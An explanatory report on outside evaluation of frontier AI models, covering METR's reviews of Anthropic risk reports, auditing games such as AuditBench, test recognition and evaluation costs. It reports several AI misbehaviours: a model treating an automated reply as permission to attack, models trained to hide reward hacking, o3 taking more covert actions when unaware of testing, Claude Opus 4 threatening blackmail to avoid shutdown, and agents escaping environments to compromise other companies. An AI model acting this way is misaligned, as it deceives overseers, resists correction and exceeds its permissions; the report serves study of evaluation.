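An evaluator can learn things from transcripts that an attack rate or the final actions alone would not show. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

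AISI says the main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because it believes nobody will be hurt.

AISI also has classifiers switched off to test what a model can do. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tested whether three OpenAI models could find and exploit a route into a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where their safeguards are on. The results are evidence of what someone might achieve after stealing a model's weights or defeating its safeguards.

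### Reviewing a developer's argument: the February Risk Report

METR collected no new test results for its review of the February Risk Report. It judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

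The confidential supplement contained the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. In correspondence, Anthropic added an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR also drew on its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026). For that review, Anthropic had shared five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

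The survey questions were especially useful. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so sixteen "unlikely" answers cannot establish that the chance is very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

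METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. The key question appeared in a table about abilities the company did not expect to see within three months. Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR's own randomized trials had also made it skeptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

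Two other objections required only a careful reading of the public report. Anthropic argued that risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. But progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous if AI systems ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analyzed all the results, while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that AI would automate it before, say, dangerous work in biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

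METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own measurements of the model and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The private correspondence also supported this conclusion, but METR did not consider it sufficient on its own. Even with extensive non-public access, METR relied partly on the model's public record, which an unreleased model does not have.

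METR published the review in two versions because Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to the criticism. The original review assesses the report as it stood on April 27, and the updated one assesses the report as METR expected it to read after revision. The original contains two objections that the updated version drops:

- One of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The accurate result was fifteen employees who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. METR classed this as a significant issue.
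- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of its report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR classed this as minor.

METR learned of the first error from Anthropic's private correspondence and could not have found it in the public report. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion. METR recommends the original version to readers because it covers the report as METR received it.

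### Two reviews of the August Risk Report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered more, including models the company had not released. METR reviewed two of its sections with very different levels of access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic defends eight main claims in the section, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that company safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. A reviewer with only the document can judge whether the claims support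 the conclusion and whether the stated evidence supports the claims, but would need access to Anthropic's monitoring to check that it works as described.

METR had much more information for the second section, on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data from inside the company. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning threshold so that a model will reach it before the danger becomes serious.

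On the same day, November 5, METR published the wider study behind this review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with its researchers.

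Readers of the study get METR's main conclusions but little of the evidence for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and increase the risks METR was worried about. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell roughly how much is missing. But they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

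### Who controls the published text

The terms of these four METR engagements differed, as did the use that developers made of them.

| Engagement (2026) | Developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report, automated research (May) | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Review and approval by OpenAI's legal and communications staff | No changes to METR's conclusions or tone |
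| August Risk Report, misalignment (October) | Redaction of any part and a veto | No redactions, minor changes to wording and clarity |
| August Risk Report, automated research (November) | Redaction of non-public information | Main conclusions intact, most of the key evidence in the accompanying study redacted |

A veto can affect the public record even if the published reviews show no sign of it. If developers blocked the harshest reviews, the published ones would look reassuring and truthfully report that nobody had redacted anything. One protection is to let the evaluator announce the engagement at the start. Throughout the process, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people might have noticed if the review had never appeared.

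An informal promise offers less protection than a contract. METR understood that OpenAI would check the Sol report only for confidential information and would not interfere with its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it supports trying out such arrangements before making them more formal.

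METR wants to limit developers to redaction, without a general veto. The November terms also let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is better for readers, although the November study shows how much a developer can withhold through redaction alone.

### Models and records that the public cannot reach

All these engagements involved things the public could not buy at the time, most obviously unreleased models. Some of these models go on sale soon afterwards, like Claude Opus 4.5, which AISI examined for misalignment in a pre-release snapshot. The gap between public and non-public access is bigger for models that stay inside the company. METR's November study covered three recent ones under the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed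 up its own development?*, and even METR did not get Anthropic's real internal codenames.

These internal models mattered because Anthropic's staff were using them for research. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An outsider could calculate a similar trend from released models, but that trend would lack the newest models' scores and might show the acceleration months late.

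An evaluator with non-public access can also examine versions of a model without some of its safeguards. A model with its classifiers switched off may still refuse a request because of its training, while a helpful-only model may still have its classifiers on. An evaluator who has only one of these versions can underestimate what a determined attacker could do, so it matters which version a report describes.

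Training records can help explain a result. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. An outsider with only benchmark scores could not have told these explanations apart. Anthropic's August report also has a section on whether the processes used to train its models could have produced hidden misalignment, which evaluators can assess only indirectly from test results.

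Records of a company's own conduct are perhaps the least public material that evaluators examine. The August report describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, confines the models during training, and reviews them before staff may use them. Evaluators can also test such safeguards directly. AISI has a team that attacks frontier developers' internal monitors, and METR staff have done similar work while based at Anthropic and OpenAI.

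Access to staff provides a different kind of evidence, which is not always strong. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Six months earlier, METR had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people judge such effects poorly, and the same doubt applies to this figure. The benchmark trend is better evidence because it doesn't depend on employees' impressions of their own work, although it uses Anthropic's version of the index.

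Evaluators with non-public access also rarely see everything. OpenAI chose which incidents to describe to METR, and Anthropic provided summaries of its follow-up conversations with employees. An evaluator can check whether the material is consistent and ask for more, but may not know what the developer left out.

### How long evaluators have

Published testing periods range from days, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, to months. METR's review of the February report took just over seven weeks from the first documents to the finished text, and was published nearly two weeks later. The November study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express. When METR employees attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, each exercise lasted three weeks.

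These periods are not directly comparable. A tester who gets a model a few days before launch has a deadline, while a document reviewer may have a long period that includes days of waiting for answers. Evaluators also don't always report how long they had. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives neither a start date nor the number of days of access, so readers cannot tell whether METR could have replaced the data spoiled by cheating if it had had more time.

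A longer review can be more thorough but may arrive too late to affect a decision. METR's criticism of the February report appeared after Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. Its November review judged the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on July 15. By November, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4, and METR could comment on them only because its wider study continued into October.

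## Does non-public access change what evaluators find?

METR and AISI learned things about unreleased models that no customer could have learned. Their findings do not show how much they would have missed with less access, because they also had more experience than most outsiders and asked different questions. A fair comparison would keep the model fixed and vary only what investigators can see. The researchers running it would also need to know whether the model has a flaw, since an investigator who reports nothing may have missed one or may be right. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and check which investigators find it.

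### An auditing game with four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in training by exploiting errors in the scoring) and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

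The team that failed appears to have had only an API, without the weights or the training data. The other teams could examine the model's activations and search the training data for whatever had produced the behavior. This difference suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more. Testing that would require one team with only the weights and another with only the data. The distinction matters in practice because a developer might agree to share one and refuse the other.

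Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and the teams were equally able, there would still be a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access.

Other studies suggest that investigators can learn very different things from data and outputs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests of a model's outputs caught almost nothing unless the auditor already knew what to look for, while a check of the training data revealed the problem. In another auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

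### AuditBench

Human teams cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that has no memory of earlier rounds. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellows program.

The researchers planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some copies flattered every user, some grew skeptical when a conversation turned to specific AI regulation, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behavior to some copies with conversations that demonstrated it and to others with documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to admit to the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

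The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every run it could chat with the target and write its system prompt, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool got 16 runs on each model, or 896 in total.

The most successful tools were black-box. Prefilling makes the target begin its reply with words the investigator chooses. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. These can help because a model trained to hide something as an assistant may still reveal it when writing in another role. In the scaffolded versions, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran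 them all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, unscaffolded | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard tests | Black-box | 30.9% |
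| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

Honesty steering shifts the target model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It did worst because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent pursued those leads.

Honesty steering was one of five white-box tools. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
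|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From demonstrations | Weaker | About 34% with or without them |
| From documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| From demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

Since each row covers 14 models, the average effect across all 56 is close to zero. On the hardest targets, in the last row, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

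Some white-box tools did help with particular behaviors. On one version of the model that was skeptical of regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features people can interpret, raised this to 8 by pointing the agent toward AI policy, but scaffolded prefilling raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favored Anthropic's staff, while with scaffolded user sampling the agent found that behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model.

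These results are weaker evidence against white-box access than they appear. A perfect investigator could ignore an unhelpful tool, so extra access would never make its results worse. When Haiku did worse with a tool, it was using it badly. In one case, the sparse autoencoder showed features about programming contest formats, a clue to the hidden behavior of faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles. More capable agents may narrow this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Sheshadri and colleagues also added tools one at a time, so the results do not show what a skilled team could do with all of them together.

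The results may also overstate how well white-box tools work, because the researchers trained each behavior into the model directly. Such narrow training leaves traces in the activations that are fairly easy to read. A behavior that emerged gradually over a long training process might be harder to detect.

### Black-box does not mean public

AuditBench's baseline, ordinary chat, is roughly what a customer has. The black-box tools that succeeded need control over how the conversation reaches the model. A closed model's public API may not allow that, so their success does not show that public access is enough. For example, a customer who cannot remove the conversation format cannot use even a simple technique like text completion.

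Part of the rise from 35.5% to 58.0% might therefore come from non-public access, although the developer would not have to reveal any weights or activations. The rest came from using the access better. Without scaffolding, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Queries can be enough on their own when a model is simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on 32 small models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They left eight models unaltered and planted one flaw in each of the other 24. If *f*(*x*) is the log-odds of a bad outcome that the original model gives for a patient with characteristics *x*, the flawed model gives

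*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*)

One kind of flaw set δ to −1 for a chosen group of patients, such as those above a certain age with a particular symptom, and to 0 for everyone else. This cut the group's predicted odds by about 63%, since *e*^−1 is about 0.37.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by submitting invented patients and reading the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The researchers also measured how well it could describe what two unaltered neural networks computed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.951 with access to the networks' weights and 0.947 without it.

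Frontier models are much harder to audit this way. A stroke model takes 25 inputs and returns an exact number, so an auditor can change one input and see what happens. A language model accepts almost any text, and its replies vary between tries. The comparison with weights also covered only networks without planted flaws, so it measured how well auditors could describe a network, not whether they could detect flaws.

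The study does show that a success rate can hide false or minor reports. Astra reported many faults besides the planted ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. AuditBench has a related weakness, because an agent can succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. An auditor of a real model has no answer key and would have to investigate all ten.

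### The argument from missed dangers

Charnock and colleagues base much of their case for access on false negatives, in which an evaluation fails to detect a dangerous ability that a model has. They worry that a developer might release a dangerous model because an evaluator with too little access found nothing.

A model can fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, its safety training makes it refuse, or it does not try. It can also fail because a classifier blocks the reply or the evaluator's software is inadequate. A customer sees much the same failure in each case. Testing a helpful-only model rules out most refusals, and turning off the classifiers rules out blocking. The chain of thought can show whether the model was trying. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not. As evaluators eliminate the other explanations, a failure becomes better evidence that the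 model cannot do the task.

The value of stronger elicitation can be put in numbers. Let π be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and let *e* be the probability that the evaluation detects the ability if it exists. If the evaluation never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing,

*P*(dangerous | nothing found) = π(1 − *e*) / (1 − π*e*)

Suppose π is 20%. If an evaluator would detect the ability 35.5% of the time, the rate for ordinary chat in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability only to 13.9%. At 58%, the rate for the best tool, it falls to 9.5%. A detection rate of 90% would lower it to 2.4%. AuditBench measured hidden behaviors, not dangerous abilities, so its rates only illustrate how little a clean result lowers the probability when detection is poor.

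The argument is sound, but it lacks an estimate of how much each kind of access raises *e* for a closed frontier model. Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models. AuditBench shows that *e* depends on the evaluator's skill as well as the access, and that *e* can fall when an investigator gets a tool it cannot use well.

Access can also reduce false alarms. An evaluator with more time and information can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether a mistake in the setup caused it. Developers have a reason to want this, since an outside report that exaggerates a danger could delay a release.

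Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make a broader version of the argument. They compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope and describe most of it as, in effect, asking a machine whether it is safe. This understates what black-box testing can find. AuditBench's models rarely admitted to their behaviors, but the agent still reliably identified several of them from ordinary conversation, because behaviors such as flattery are visible in a model's normal responses. Tlaie and Farrell also concede that black-box assessments have identified real risks. Tlaie also worked on the paper with Charnock, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the same view.

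Access to a model's activations can reveal information that never reaches its output. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to hold information about a user's gender without revealing it. When asked directly, the model replied that it had no such information, but its activations carried strong signals for "female". The researchers chose this example for clarity, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

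### Models that recognize a test

Better elicitation may not help if a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this problem is now the main reason for evaluators to see inside models. Apollo wrote the paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside auditing. Apollo tests models for frontier developers and would benefit from the access it recommends, but the paper does include measurements.

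The most direct evidence comes from a project Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They then edited its chain of thought and let it continue from the altered text. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

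This is close to the ideal comparison, because the model stays the same and only its apparent belief about the situation changes. The two comparisons start from different baselines, so they do not give a single estimate, and edited reasoning might affect a model in ways that its own reasoning would not. Still, both results are in the same direction. If the higher rate in the first comparison is closer to how o3 behaves outside tests, the unedited test missed nearly half of the covert actions.

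A customer could not have run the experiment, because it requires permission to rewrite a closed model's reasoning. Researchers could run a similar one on an open-weight model.

Reading the chain of thought may not be enough, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and estimated a 6.5% rate of unspoken recognition, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model stated. Another technique for turning activations into text detected signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. Nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognized, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate. Such a tool might also respond to text that merely looks like a test.

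How much recognition distorts a result depends on how common it is in that particular test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *b* of cases when it believes they are real and a share *a* when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a share *r* of the tests. The evaluator observes

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

If *b* is 10% and the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, the observed rate falls only to about 9.4% when the model recognizes 6.5% of tests, but to 1% when it recognizes 90%. A low average recognition rate is reassuring only if the model is no better at recognizing the tests that matter most. Tests for dramatic misbehavior often involve unusual situations, which may be the easiest to recognize.

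Apollo's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this can limit an outside evaluation. Apollo found low rates of deception but raised the concern that the model might have behaved well because it recognized the tests, which would make the low rates a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to the developer's full evaluation reports and transcripts could help evaluators determine whether this was the case. Apollo's short testing period may have contributed to this uncertainty as much as its limited access did.

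Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tools that developers use to address models' recognition of tests. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehavior. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do this. They can make the tests more realistic, or study how people use the model after release, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

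### The objection that access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that the results are useful. Access alone does not guarantee this, because an evaluator can have every document and every set of weights and still draw a conclusion that the material does not support.

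Developers' own research is a good way to check whether access changes findings, because developers already have full access to their models. In May 2025, Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers set out to get this result and kept closing off the model's other options until it appeared. The test showed that the model could behave this way in a contrived situation but gave little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary use, although many headlines suggested otherwise. One of the researchers defended the test as a deliberate demonstration of what the risks look like.

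A July 2025 report from AISI found similar weaknesses in much of the research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Many studies relied on anecdotes and had neither hypotheses nor control conditions. More access would not have fixed this, because researchers can include or omit a control condition whether they have only an API or the model's weights.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and what claims that supports, as biologists do when they read a paper. METR reasoned the same way when it criticized Anthropic's staff survey, whose answer options were too coarse to support the conclusion.

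Non-public access can also give evaluators more material than they can check. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, notes that calls for embedded evaluation are growing while researchers still disagree about what makes an evaluation good. Agents now produce more records of their actions than people can read. When outside evaluators investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, they used other AI agents to search the records, and acknowledged that this had limitations and biases. The evaluators had unusual access to the records, but their conclusions also depended on how well those AI agents searched them.

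Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. This difficulty applies to a government institute's pre-release simulation as much as to a student's questionnaire.

### Flaws that outsiders found without special access

Evaluators can find some flaws without non-public access. The AI company Cognition promoted its coding agent Devin with impressive demonstrations and strong results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. But Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, report that in hands-on trials Devin failed unexpectedly with some software tools and got stuck producing slow, faulty code when problems became complicated. They also point out that GPT-5 could not draw an accurate map of the United States, which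 anyone with an account could discover.

These are flaws in reliability, but the censorship that CAISI found in Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that the public can find more serious problems too. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, has worked on attacks that get a model to reveal personal information from its training data, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). The leaked information appears in the model's output, where a customer could see it too, whatever access a researcher uses to develop the attack.

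Public evaluators also have an advantage in numbers. Thousands of users try a released model on problems that no evaluation team would think of, under the conditions that matter to them. They are likely to find common faults quickly, but much less likely to find faults that appear only under rare conditions or that the model has learned to conceal.

### Where the gain is measured and where it is argued

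Some questions can be answered only with non-public access, so no experiment is needed to show that access matters for them. In mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken out of their intended environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz observes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the labs could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Outsiders also could not have caught the miscounted survey answer that METR corrected. Without access, they have almost nothing to analyze about a company's conduct unless the company or a victim discloses it.

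Evaluators can, however, try to answer questions about a model's behavior with or without non-public access. The evidence that this access helps varies widely from question to question.

| Question | Access that might help | Evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden behavior? | Control of the conversation format | Measured: up to 22.5 points in AuditBench, with scaffolding |
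| Does the model have a hidden behavior? | Activations | Measured, but mixed: a gain on the easiest targets and a loss on the hardest |
| Did someone plant harmful examples in training? | Training data | Measured on small models with planted examples |
| Does the model act differently when it recognizes a test? | Editing the chain of thought | Measured on o3 |
| Does a closed frontier model have dangerous abilities that customers' tests miss? | Helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, activations | Mostly argued: nobody has measured the gain for outside evaluators |

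The question in the last row matters most for release decisions. There are good reasons to expect a gain from greater access, especially from removing safeguards that would otherwise hide what a model can do. But no developer is publicly known to have given two comparable outside teams different access to the same unreleased model and compared their findings. Such a trial would need many more than four teams or many more than one model, and it would have to separately vary access to the weights, access to the training data, and the time allowed. AI agents could make it affordable, as they did for AuditBench, but the results might not apply to experienced human teams.

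## What does each kind of evaluation cost?

No one has measured what evaluators gain from non-public access to closed frontier models, so no one can say what a dollar spent on that access buys. Their spending is easier to estimate. Evaluators without such access often report their computing bills. For evaluations with non-public access, the most useful published figures are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

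### Which costs the two kinds share

An evaluation has up to seven main costs, and most of them arise whether or not the evaluator has special access.

| Cost | Any evaluation | What non-public access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | API fees or rented processors | Little, since an unreleased model needs similar computing |
| Building tasks | Writing questions, scoring programs and test environments | Little, unless the tests have to run inside the developer's systems |
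| Human comparison groups | Paying people to attempt the same tasks | Nothing |
| Expert labor | Designing tests, grading and checking results | Reading internal documents, interviewing staff |
| Security | Protecting accounts and private test questions | Protecting confidential documents and access to unreleased models |
| Legal work | Checking the terms of use | Nondisclosure agreements, access contracts, negotiation over redactions |
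| Developer's staff time | Almost none | Setting up access, answering questions, checking drafts for secrets |

Human comparison groups can cost more than the computing. METR's time horizon depends on how long tasks take skilled people, so people have to be timed doing them. If an evaluator has 100 tasks that average eight hours and pays three specialists $100 an hour to attempt each one, the total is $240,000, not counting the cost of running any models. The evaluator can reuse the times for later models, and the cost is the same whether or not those models are on sale.

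Grading can also take a lot of expert labor. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, in which 30 referees graded 39 mathematical proofs written by AI systems. Each proof had two or three referees, so the project needed between 78 and 117 reviews. Its organizers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

Even evaluators who test only public models need some security. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key that METR used to run public models (METR, 2026). Attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR investigated both incidents with its security consultants and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. A university lab could lose an API key too, but an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets has much more to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored devices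 or having them work at the developer's offices, both of which cost money.

The developer's staff time is easy to overlook because it never appears in the evaluator's accounts. The Anthropic staff who answered METR's questions about the company's risk reports would presumably otherwise have been working on models or safeguards.

### What public evaluators spend on computing

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Princeton researchers, gives an unusually complete account of computing costs. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Each run was a single attempt by an agent at a task. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average.

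Costs varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The more expensive model was not always much better. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. In most of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, having a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy.

The team paid for a large set of runs on an airline customer-service benchmark, then threw out the results after discovering that a data leak in one scaffold had made them invalid. Evaluators need to budget for mistakes like this, particularly if they have only a few days with a model and cannot start again.

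Longer tasks cost far more. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A full run on one model could therefore cost up to $20,400 (68 × $300). A single attempt that uses the full $300 costs about 160 times as much as the average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

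The first results, in September 2026, covered five models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two conjectures within the budget, and the other four solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, but all 68 attempts come to about $37,000 at the real prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

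The Astra run used non-public access but had the same tasks, software and nominal budget as the runs on the other models. The only extra cost Epoch reports came from not knowing the price. Early API access can be cheap, which suggests most of the added cost of non-public evaluation comes from documents, interviews and contracts.

Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied setups. Total spending rose to more than $220,000, and the number of conjectures solved at least once rose from two to five. Measuring the best a model can do may therefore cost many times more than measuring its typical performance. The same problem affects tests for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker may try many times.

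### Assurance levels and their prices

An evaluation with non-public access can range from a few weeks of testing to permanent oversight of a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that cover this range. Auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust at the lower levels, but check more of it themselves and assume less honesty at the higher ones.

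| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test several versions of a system and interview key staff, over weeks or a few months | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Repeat some of the company's own tests, read decision records and interview staff in several departments, over months | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
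| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Add tests of hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that the auditors have never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company claims that it never releases a model until a safety team has approved it. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and ask the team's manager how it works. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check the records for a particular release to confirm that the team had approved it. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the team make the decision. At AAL-4, the auditors would also look for evidence of a secret model that had bypassed the team.

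Brundage and colleagues describe the prices as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". They give only totals, without saying how much would go to computing, lawyers or salaries, or whether the totals include the developer's staff time. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They have relevant experience, but their employers might benefit if developers bought more audits.

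The estimates for the top two levels are especially speculative. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so they were pricing services that nobody could yet provide. They also gave both levels the same price, although AAL-4 would probably cost considerably more because it adds hardware testing and several separate teams to most of what AAL-3 requires.

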